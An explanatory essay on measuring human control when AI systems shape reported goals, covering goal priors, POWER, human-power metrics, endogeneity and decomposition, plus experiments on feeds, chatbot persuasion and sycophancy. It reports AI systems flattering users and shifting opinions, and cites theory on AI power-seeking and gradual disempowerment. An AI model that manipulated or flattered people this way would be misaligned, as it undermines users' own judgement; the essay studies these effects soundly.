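# Measuring human control when AI systems shape the goals people report

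## How a goal prior turns human control into a number

A measure of human control puts a number on how far people can bring about the things they want. Researchers first built such measures for robots and simulated agents, and some now propose them for people who live alongside capable AI systems. In one family of measures, the analyst lists the goals a person might have, estimates the chance that the person would achieve each one if they tried, and takes a weighted average of those chances. An obvious choice is to weight each goal by how likely people are to hold it. Analysts estimate that likelihood from surveys, purchases, votes and other evidence of what people want, and AI systems influence many of these sources. The weights, and therefore the measured level of control, can change even when people's abilities stay the same.

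### Why anyone wants the number

Much of the recent interest in this topic goes back to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. In its account, these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence them without meaning to, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A firm needs staff and a state needs taxpayers and officials, so neither can neglect them for long. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people lose this unintended influence, and their votes and purchases lose influence too (a consumer without wages has few purchases to withhold). Losses in one area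 then lead to losses in others, since money shapes politics and culture, and both shape the economy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the thesis on the grounds that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the case for measurement, because people who disagree about whether human influence is declining need some way to find out. Kulveit and colleagues want disempowerment quantified, but they note that whoever measures it lacks external reference points.

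The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that statistics on AI adoption don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. A firm whose programmers hand all their coding to an AI system may have lost control of its software, or it may just be building more of it. The post suggests supplementing these statistics with interviews, people's own reports, tests of whether human overseers catch cases they should flag, and formal measures of power.

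### States, goals and the control score

The formal measures share a few terms. A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. A goal is a condition a person might want the world to meet, formally defined as the set of states in which that condition holds. For example, "see a doctor within a week" is the set of all states in which the visit has happened in time. Some goals concern what happens along the way rather than the outcome, such as never entering a certain room. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that these goals also fit the definition, as long as each state includes a record of how the world got there.

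Attainment, written V(g), is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person who pursued goal g would reach it. The "would" matters. A person can have high attainment for a goal they don't hold and never will, because attainment concerns what they could do. The goal prior, written P(g), is the weight that the analyst gives to goal g when averaging, and the weights sum to 1. The control score M is the average attainment under those weights:

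M = Σ P(g) × V(g), summed over every goal g on the list.

M can be interpreted as the probability that a person attains a goal assigned to them at random according to P.

Take a town where the list has only three goals, and suppose that a survey of residents has supplied the weights.

| Goal | Weight P | Attainment V | P × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a chosen film tonight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| See a doctor within a week | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
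| Get a public office to correct a mistake | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The control score is 0.67. The P and V columns contain different kinds of facts. Attainment depends on clinics, offices and cinemas, and on how well residents find their way among them, while the weights depend on what residents want, or on what they report in the survey.

### Empowerment, which uses no goals

The oldest measure in this literature, empowerment, doesn't involve goals, so it needs no weights on them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using information theory. It treats a person's actions as messages sent into the world and the states that follow as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry about the later states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the end points of the scale as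 zero, if the actions do nothing, and log2 N bits, if the person can put the world into any of N distinguishable states at will. Eight such states make 3 bits. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the capacity measures only potential influence, because the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum is part of the calculation and nobody has to act that way.

Even here, the analyst has to choose which parts of the state matter, for example by counting the position of the furniture but not the arrangement of the dust. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a set-up with a "sensor", which picks out the components of the state that an agent seeks to control. The calculation leaves out all other components.

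A bigger problem is that a person can have a great deal of influence and still be unable to get what they want. The post on measuring disempowerment describes an AI system that gives someone a remote control for the universe without telling them what the buttons do. The channel has enormous capacity, but the person doesn't know how to use it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this. They construct environments in which an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses an interface with wide influence over things unrelated to any goal, rather than one through which the person could attain every goal on the list. They also find that when the goals exclude one another, high attainment across the list guarantees a minimum level of empowerment.

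### POWER, which averages over goals

Goals came into the formal theory through a question about AI agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power whatever they were after, and for that they needed a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their goals are reward functions. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, which is more general than a set of states (the set is the special case of 1 inside and 0 outside). The optimal value of R at a state s is the total reward, with later reward discounted, that the best possible course of action would collect from there. Average it over a distribution of reward functions, tidy it up, and the result is the quantity they call POWER:

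POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ optimal value of R at s − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. The subtraction removes the reward for starting in s, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because it receives that one state's reward forever. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An agent that can move to a neighbouring state but must come straight back falls between the two. It benefits from a better neighbour only every other step, and its POWER ranges from nearly 2/3 when γ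 is close to 0 down to about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on the function that gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end gets the maximum POWER, even though an agent there can do nothing but stay. They address this by comparing states across distributions, and prove that for most distributions, and for every γ, the state with the free choice has at least as much POWER as the state with the compulsory return. That is enough for a theorem about tendencies, but someone reporting one number for one population has to choose one distribution, and it may be one of the minority that rank the states the wrong way round.

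### Human power as an effective count of goals

Heitzig and Potham built a measure of this kind specifically for people in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). They want an AI system to protect and extend human power without guessing anyone's current goals. They argue that human goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them from behaviour. Their AI system therefore has a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would pursue each one, but no belief about which goal the person has.

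The construction has two steps. The first gives the attainment of goal g from state s, which they write as C:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the world has come to a stop in a state that does not satisfy g.
- Otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

The expectation depends on how the person would act if they pursued g, how other people act and what the AI system does. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has an attainment of 0.99³, or about 0.97. Apart from this discount for delay, C is the same as V in the control score.

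The second step combines the attainments into individual power, I:

I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over every goal g on the list.

If a person can choose among k goals and is sure of attaining whichever one they choose (ignoring the discount), each term in the sum is 1, so the sum is k and power is log2 k bits. Two such goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Because of the logarithm, power in unrelated areas of life adds. Someone with four sure options in one area (2 bits) and eight in another (3 bits) has 32 combinations, which is 5 bits.

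The exponent ζ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who chooses between two certain outcomes with a person who chooses between two coin tosses. The second person can reach four outcomes, each with attainment 1/2. With ζ at 1, both sums are 2 and the two people tie, which seems wrong. With ζ at 2, the first sum is still 2 but the second is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 0. Heitzig and Potham therefore require ζ to exceed 1, and they favour 2 for its symmetry. If each of k outcomes happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, a ζ of 2 makes power −log2 k, the negative of the log2 k bits the person would have with complete control.

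Because attainment is calculated from a model of fallible people, extra options can reduce power. For example, a person might be eleven times as likely to pick the item they want from a menu as any other given item. On a menu of ten, they get what they want 55% of the time, and with ζ at 2 their power is about 1.6 bits. On a menu of a hundred, they succeed 10% of the time and their power is 0 bits. Empowerment, the older measure, rises from 3.3 bits to 6.6 because it depends only on the best use that anyone could make of the menu. Heitzig and Potham derive a formula that puts the optimum for this person at exactly ten items. Accounting for human error is a real advantage over empowerment, and it matters for AI systems that can produce options faster than anyone can read them.

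No prior appears in the formula for I, but the plain sum amounts to an equal weight on every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit. With N goals on the list,

I(s) = log2 N + log2 (the average of C(s, g)^ζ with weight 1/N on each goal).

When ζ = 1, that average is the control score M with equal weights. POWER, individual power and M are thus closely related, and each needs P or an equivalent.

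### Weights from people, and endogeneity

An equal count treats trivial and vital goals alike. Suppose the attainments of the town's first two goals were swapped, so that residents could watch the film they want nine times in ten but see a doctor within the week only half the time. Hardly anyone in the town would consider the two situations equally good. Yet individual power, with ζ at 2 and no discount, would stay at 0.29 bits, and the average with equal weights would stay at 0.60. Only the control score with the survey's weights would change, dropping from 0.67 to 0.55.

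An elicited prior is a goal prior that the analyst estimates from what people say or choose. It carries information about the importance of each goal that an equal count leaves out. The most direct way to get it is a survey. If 500 of 1,000 residents name prompt medical care as the thing they most want, that goal gets a weight of 0.5. The analyst can also base the weights on each goal's share of spending, clicks or votes. Conversations with AI assistants are a newer source, and the analyst can count how many requests serve each goal. None of these sources is neutral. Spending gives the rich more weight than the poor, and people can only click on what a screen shows them.

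In the conclusion of the 2026 theory, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the AI system starts out ignorant of human goals and gradually learns about them. An expected value under "a changing prior over goals" would then replace the plain sum over goals. When ζ = 1, the expected value inside the logarithm is M with a continually updated elicited prior.

If the goal prior is updated, it matters what updates it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a goal prior for a related purpose, calculating how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, and they allow it to be a frequency taken from a deployed system's logs. They also assume that the prior is fixed before the interaction starts and does not depend on what the AI system does. That seems reasonable within a single short interaction but is much harder to believe over years. This year's logs record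 people whom last year's system advised, entertained and sold things to, so that history affects next year's score through any prior estimated from those logs.

Endogeneity is the name for the failure of that assumption: the goal prior depends on the AI systems whose effect on human control the score is supposed to measure. Economists use the same word for a variable that the process under study helps to determine. Let a stand for the AI systems in use. The score is then

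M(a) = Σ P_a(g) × V_a(g),

with the subscript on both factors. V_a belongs there, since how AI systems change what people can attain is the thing one wants to know. P_a is the intruder. It can arise because AI systems change what people want, or because they change the records from which the analyst infers what people want, as when a recommender decides which goals get a chance to be clicked on. A school that could decide after the exams how much each subject counts towards its ranking would be in a similar position, and its ranking could rise in a year when its pupils learned less.

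The gradual disempowerment thesis suggests that this problem may not be rare. Kulveit and colleagues describe voting and consumer choice as the explicit means by which people keep large systems in line with their interests. These are also two of the main places an analyst would look for P. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that culture shapes the preferences it reflects. If AI systems come to produce much of the culture and mediate many purchases, the process that reduces V also changes P, and someone who sees only M cannot tell which of the two has changed.

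## How a shift in goals can raise the score while control falls

Suppose a town hands much of its administration to AI systems, and another AI system provides residents with films, games and conversation at home. The residents have three possible goals: deciding how the town runs its services (A), having good entertainment at home (B), and changing the rules that AI services follow (C).

An analyst asks 1,000 residents which of the three they most want, before the handover and again a few years later. In the first survey, 400 choose A, 200 choose B and 400 choose C. In the second, 150 choose A, 700 choose B and 150 choose C. The analyst uses these shares as weights and works out the attainments separately, from how the council, the entertainment and the AI services operate.

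| Goal | Weight before | Weight after | Attainment before | Attainment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: decide how the town runs its services | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B: have good entertainment at home | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C: change the rules AI services follow | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Before the handover every goal has an attainment of 0.6, so the control score is 0.60 whatever the weights. Afterwards the score is 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.72. It has risen by a fifth, even though a resident who tries to influence the town's services, or the rules of the AI systems that now run them, has half the chance of success she had before. If the analyst keeps the weights from the first survey, the score falls to 0.42.

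| | Attainment before | Attainment after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Weights after | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Only the 0.60 in the top left and the 0.72 in the bottom right are scores for combinations of goals and services that the town actually had. The 0.42 is the score residents would have had if they had kept their old goals under the new services, and the other 0.60 is the score they would have had if they had acquired their new goals while the old services were still in place.

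Part of the shift is enough to hide the loss. If w is the weight on entertainment after the handover, the score is 0.3 + 0.6w, which returns to 0.60 when w is 0.5. So the score would not change if 300 residents in 1,000 moved to B from the other two goals.

### Splitting the change in two

The obvious remedy is to divide the rise of 0.12 into a part due to attainment and a part due to the weights. Write P₀ and V₀ for the weights and attainments before the handover, and P₁ and V₁ for those after it. The change in the score is

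ΔM = Σ P₁V₁ − Σ P₀V₀.

Adding and subtracting Σ P₀V₁ (the 0.42 in the table) gives

ΔM = Σ P₀(V₁ − V₀) + Σ (P₁ − P₀)V₁ = −0.18 + 0.30.

The attainment part is −0.18 and the weight part is +0.30. But the analyst could just as well have added and subtracted Σ P₁V₀, the 0.60 in the bottom left:

ΔM = Σ P₁(V₁ − V₀) + Σ (P₁ − P₀)V₀ = 0.12 + 0.

Now attainment accounts for the whole rise and the weights for none of it. Both lines add up to exactly 0.12, but one implies that the residents gained and the other that they lost.

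The −0.18 comes from changing attainment first. This order measures the new services against the goals residents had when the services arrived, then counts the change of goals as an improvement because residents have come to want what they can now easily get. The +0.12 comes from changing the weights first. In this order, the shift in goals doesn't change the score because all three goals are still equally attainable, and the new services are then measured against the new goals. The order of calculation doesn't show what happened first in the town or what caused what.

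The two orders differ by the interaction, Σ (P₁ − P₀)(V₁ − V₀), which is 0.30 here. It is positive because weight moved from the two goals that became harder to the one that became easier. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) derives the same term for any outcome that depends on two factors by adding and subtracting the outcomes of the four combinations, here 0.72 − 0.60 − 0.42 + 0.60. Whichever factor changes second is credited with the whole interaction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the goal prior is independent of the AI system, which rules out a shift that the system causes. If nothing else moves the weights either, P₁ equals P₀ and the whole change in the score comes from V.

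An analyst can report the interaction separately or divide it between the other two parts. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does both for a change in the average exposure of job postings. Its main calculation reports the interaction as a third part, and a check based on Kitagawa's 1955 method gives half of it to each of the other two. The paper's findings agree under both methods. In the town, however, reporting the interaction separately gives −0.18 for attainment, 0 for the weights and +0.30 for the interaction, while dividing it equally gives −0.03 for attainment and +0.15 for the weights.

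The equal split is also the average of the two orders. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) identifies it as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, and objects that it merges scenarios a researcher may want to keep apart. The objection seems right for the town, where the attainment part of −0.03 is the midpoint between a serious loss and a moderate gain, and nobody there experienced it. The same figure would result if both orders gave −0.03, but then the services would have become slightly worse by anyone's goals.

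### Squaring attainment does not help

The analyst squares each attainment before adding them up, using the exponent that Heitzig and Potham favour. Their sum is unweighted, but she can add the survey's weights. The weighted average of squared attainment is 0.36 before the handover. Afterwards it is 0.594 under the current weights and 0.234 under the old ones. Measured as the base-2 logarithm of this average, power rises by 0.72 bits under the current weights but falls by 0.62 bits under the old ones.

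Squaring makes the apparent gain larger, 65% instead of 20%. With the square, a unit of weight on B adds nine times as much to the score as a unit on A, compared with three times as much without it. The exponent is meant to favor reliability, so in the town it raises the score when attainment is concentrated on entertainment.

Squaring attainment also changes the sign of the average over the two orders. The attainment part is −0.126 if attainment changes first and +0.234 if the weights do, so the average is +0.054, compared with −0.03 for the plain score. An analyst who reports the average would therefore call the same events a small loss or a small gain, depending on an exponent she chose for other purposes.

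### What economists do when tastes change

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. A cost-of-living index compares the least a household would have to spend to reach the same standard of living at the prices on two different dates. In practice, statisticians calculate it by averaging price changes, using weights taken from household budgets. Prices correspond to attainments, and budget shares correspond to the goal prior. Tastes may change between the two dates, and Fisher and Shell analysed how this affects the index in *The Economic Theory of Price Indices* (1972).

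The options depend on what the index is for. In *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement*, Martin (2020) distinguishes a conditional index, which holds tastes fixed to isolate the effect of prices, from an unconditional one, which lets tastes change too, so it can change even when prices don't. He splits the unconditional index into a price part, calculated with the new tastes, and a taste part, calculated at the old prices. This order gave +0.12 and 0 in the town. The control score with current weights is an unconditional measure, since it compares new residents' goals under the new attainments with old residents' goals under the old ones.

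Unconditional indices have defenders, and *Taste Shock* accepts both treating every change in taste as if it were a change in price and holding tastes constant. The choice can determine whether the index rises or falls. Martin applied Redding and Weinstein's unconditional method to scanner data on food and drink and found that the estimated taste effects outweighed the price effects. Low or moderate increases in the conditional index became declines in the unconditional one. Something similar happens in the town, where a change in what people want turns a loss into a gain.

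Most official practice favours the conditional index, and the National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) finds strong arguments for it. One is that satisfaction has no natural unit that stays the same when tastes change. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, give the example of a person who loved cartoons as a child and loves coffee as an adult. Her choices can't reveal which gave her more satisfaction, because she can't choose her age. One can, however, ask which of two budgets she would prefer at a given age. The control score avoids part of this problem because it is a probability, so 0.60 and 0.72 are on the same scale in both surveys. But a 0.72 chance of getting what one wants now isn't necessarily more control than a 0.60 chance of getting what one used to want.

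An analyst who holds tastes fixed must still choose which period's tastes to use. Fisher and Shell chose current tastes. As Martin presents their argument, the interesting question for compensation is how much money a person with today's tastes would need today to be as well off as last year's budget would have made her, and past tastes are obsolete for that purpose. Baqaee and Burstein also use current tastes when looking back, because they consider them more relevant than past ones. For looking ahead, they note that initial tastes are more convenient because the analyst can observe them. The Törnqvist formula, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its chained consumer price index, averages the budget shares of the two periods and so roughly corresponds to using average tastes.

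In the town example, the economists' preferred choice gives +0.12, the Bureau's formula gives −0.03, and only the tastes that Fisher and Shell set aside as obsolete give −0.18. The economists' preference for current tastes is a poor reason to conclude that the residents lost nothing, because it rests on the purpose of a price index. If the state wants to compensate pensioners for inflation, it has to compensate the pensioners who are alive now, however they came to like coffee. A measure of disempowerment should instead detect whether people lost something because of the AI systems, and those same systems may have produced the new weights. Baqaee and Burstein list advertising among the causes of taste change, along with ageing, illness and fads, and their main calculation treats them all alike. They address firms' choice of advertising only in an extension. Judging whether a particular change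 of goals is objectionable requires a separate argument, which the theory of price indices doesn't supply.

Surveying people every year, updating the weights, and adding up only the changes in attainment would be an unreliable fix. Statisticians call this method chaining. When tastes change, a chained total depends on the path between the two dates as well as on the dates themselves. Baqaee and Burstein show this with a model of the US economy in the Covid-19 recession, using the falls in employment and the shifts in spending between January and May 2020. In the version where it is hardest for industries to replace one input with another, the economy's capacity to produce what people want fell by 16.2% judged by pre-pandemic tastes, but by only 10.1% judged by tastes during the pandemic, because production fell most in sectors whose output people also wanted less, such as transport. Chained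 consumption falls by the larger figure if the supply shocks come first and by the smaller one if the taste shocks do. If tastes change first in the slump and also return first in the recovery, chained consumption ends up as much as 6% higher than it began, although every price and quantity is back where it was.

The same illusion can arise in the town. If the weights change first and attainment changes afterwards, the chained total rises by 0.12. If the council then takes its services back, and residents recover their old goals before their old powers, the total rises by another 0.18. It is then 0.30 higher, even though the town is back where it started.

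If the weights come from behaviour, they can also change when people's goals haven't. Shoppers buy less of something when its price rises even if they like it as much as ever, and economists have to separate this substitution from a change in taste. The distinction can greatly affect estimates of welfare. Between 1947 and 2014, as spending moved towards industries with slow productivity growth, measured US productivity rose by 60%. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that if the move came entirely from changing tastes and rising incomes, and not from substitution, the rise that matters for welfare was 47%. A resident may make a similar substitution, spending her evenings with the entertainment system because the council has stopped answering her letters. Her clicks would add weight to B even though she wants A as much as before, so the analyst would record a shift in goals that hasn't happened.

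### When the score misleads, and in which direction

The simplest case to diagnose is when the weights change and attainment doesn't. Suppose the second survey had been late, and residents had already had the new services for a year before their goals changed. The score would rise from 0.42 to 0.72 during that change, although nobody's abilities had improved. There is no interaction here, so both orders assign the whole 0.30 to the weights. Whatever the weights, the score always lies between the lowest and highest attainment on the list. The same shift in goals therefore distorts the score more when attainments are far apart, and it had no effect while all three were at 0.6.

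If both factors change, the direction in which the attainments move matters more than the size of the shift. When no attainment falls and some goal with positive weight becomes easier, the attainment part is positive under any weights, and the two orders can disagree only about its size. They can disagree about its sign only if some goals become easier and others harder, as in the town. Before choosing any weights, an analyst can therefore check whether the attainments all moved the same way.

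Weights can also move towards goals that are hard to attain, and then the score understates control. After the handover, the town's score is 0.72. A campaign then persuades the council to open a complaints office, which raises the attainment of A and C from 0.3 to 0.4 and leaves B at 0.9. The campaign also revives interest in how the town works, so the weights return to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The score drops to 0.50, even though every goal is at least as attainable as before. The attainment part is positive in either order (0.03 or 0.08), but the weight part is negative and larger (−0.25 or −0.30). Baqaee and Burstein point out a similar defect in chained indices, which can assign a lower value to a strictly larger set of affordable goods.

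In the shopping data, tastes tend to shift in this less flattering direction. Baqaee and Burstein find that prices generally rose for products in growing demand, so standard indices understated inflation by about 4% over fifteen years, judged by 2019 tastes. For food and drink, Martin finds that indices based on current tastes exceed those based on earlier tastes by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year, depending on the category. One likely reason is that demand pushes up the price of scarce goods. This effect is weaker for goals like B, since one more resident who wants entertainment at home hardly makes the AI system worse at providing it. The price evidence therefore shows that realistic shifts in weights can matter, but it is a poor guide to which way they would bias a control score.

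## Evidence that AI systems move people's goals and the records of them

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems change what people want comes from randomised experiments with feeds and chatbots. Evidence on whether they change only the records of what people want comes mainly from studies of online surveys.

Either kind of change could explain why so many more residents named home entertainment in the town's second survey. A few years with a very good entertainment system may have won over 500 people. Or perhaps residents still want a say in how the town is run, and the survey firm unknowingly collected hundreds of answers written by AI systems. The control score is 0.72 in both cases. Better fieldwork would catch the AI-written answers, but if residents' goals have changed, the survey is already accurate and better fieldwork would produce the same score.

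### Feeds

A feed algorithm chooses which posts a social media user sees and in what order. The first large trials suggested that it hardly affects political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this substantially changed the political content users saw and made them less active, but the academics detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

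*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for some participants and adding more for others, while control groups kept their original feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each shift with three years or more of the long-run rise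 in partisan animosity in the United States. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale in surveys within the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

Warmth towards a party isn't a goal, but the experiment illustrates a risk of inferring goals from behaviour. Reordering the feed had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked posts, so an analyst with only the engagement data would have missed the change in feeling. Asking people about the extension wouldn't have helped much either, because 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

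Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the trial. The closing survey asked participants to rank policy areas by priority, which is much closer to measuring a goal prior than the usual question about agreement with a statement. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had used the chronological feed before the trial, the average share of priorities typical of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, was 37.8% for those who stayed on that feed and 42.5% for those who switched to the algorithm. The difference was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7), so the true effect could be anything from trivial to large. Switching also moved views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald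 Trump, but had no significant effect on party identification or hostility between parties.

Switching the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following them after the algorithm was off, so their chronological feeds still reflected its earlier recommendations. This could also explain the null result at Meta, where the trial switched algorithms off for people who had already used them for years. It also makes a comparison prior harder to find, because people who stop using an AI system or leave a platform don't necessarily end up with the goals they would have had without it.

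Suppose a feed moved weight towards entertainment in the town by the same 4.7 points. After the handover, this would raise the control score by 0.6 × 0.047, or about 0.03. Hiding the whole loss takes a shift of 30 points, so the feed would have produced about a sixth of that shift in seven weeks. How much this matters depends on whether the effect keeps growing or levels off, which the trial is too short to show.

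### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be about the same size, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points relative to a control group. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them after the initial phase. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

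A year later, some of the same researchers compared chatbots with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI systems, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

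| Persuader | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

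These shifts mostly faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months, so the remaining 1.9 points suggest that a small part of the shift fades much more slowly. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and control groups. Neither set of experiments shows whether the lasting effects add up over many such conversations.

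In one of the 2026 experiments, participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect of either when participants faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An analyst who derived a goal prior from the first gifts would have given the charity extra weight because of an effect that was no longer detectable at the second decision.

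It is less clear that people's goals changed, even briefly. A tenant who wants affordable housing might support rent controls, then oppose them after a chatbot gives her thirty claims about housing supply. She still wants affordable housing but has changed her mind about how to get it. The importance of checkable claims fits this interpretation, since factual claims mainly change beliefs. Whether the goal prior changes therefore depends partly on how the analyst words the list of goals. If the list includes "rent controls", that item loses weight, but if it has only "affordable housing", the prior stays the same. A list of ends is less exposed to this kind of persuasion than a list of policies, but a persuader can still argue that one end matters more than another.

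### Chatbots that only answer questions

AI-written summaries can shift readers' opinions even when no one has asked the AI to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default ones, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The difference was twice as large when the researchers deliberately gave the summaries a liberal slant.

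The default effect is small, and it wasn't significant in any group when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Participants also answered right after reading, so the effect may have been brief. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, report the same general kind of effect among 2,004 people who viewed mock pages of search results. They varied whether an AI summary appeared, its position on the page, and whether it stressed benefits or harms. Exposure to such text is now very common, and Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read these summaries. A small push in a consistent direction could therefore affect a population average more than a strong push that few people receive.

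Chatbots also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and take their side. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted either to affirm what users had done or not to. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again, which is a problem for developers who train systems on user ratings. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also reports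 that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

This result concerns personal goals more directly than the political experiments do. People might name making up with a friend when asked what they want, and participants wanted it less after a single conversation with the affirming chatbot than after one with a less agreeable chatbot. Beliefs may again explain part of the difference, since someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the affirming chatbot with a friend's advice or with no advice, and they measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so the result shows only the short-term effect of making a chatbot more affirming.

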